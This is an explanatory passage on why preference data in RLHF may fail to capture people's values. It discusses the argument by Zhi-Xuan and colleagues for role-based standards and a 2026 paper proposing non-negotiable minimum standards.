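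Another objection is that annotators usually judge how good an answer is of its kind, for instance how well it follows the instructions, and this judgement can differ both from their own interests and from what they would think best overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, and many of them might also agree on reflection that authors should have a veto. Adding up the answers about enjoyment would not reveal that second view. And when two values are so different that a person can't rank the options, giving each option a single score ranks them anyway.

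Preference data can still be useful. In the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, RLHF already works differently from how its name suggests. Annotators apply standards such as harmlessness and truthfulness, and a machine can learn an approximation of those standards from their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make this explicit by aligning an assistant with the standards appropriate to its role, which everyone affected should help to negotiate. On this view, it matters a great deal that OpenAI's experts knew its policies and its general users didn't, because the two groups were probably applying different standards.

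The objection is strongest against ordinary preference pairs, whose answers differ in many ways at once. Better-designed pairs could rule out some of the competing reasons for a preference, but someone has to think of those reasons before building the pairs. If an annotator also prefers the refusal when both answers are equally well written, and prefers to help the parent, then privacy between adults becomes a more likely reason than style or a general dislike of snooping. Written explanations also help, to the extent that people know their own motives.

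*Position* (2026), a later paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, also argues that matching preferences is the wrong goal, but for a different reason. It argues that even if we could recover people's values perfectly, coherent and locally legitimate preferences would still often cause social harm, and people with harmful values might endorse those values when they negotiate. It proposes non-negotiable minimum standards that would overrule many actual preferences. These standards can't come from preference data, however well a reward model learns it, so the people who set them would have to defend them on other grounds.
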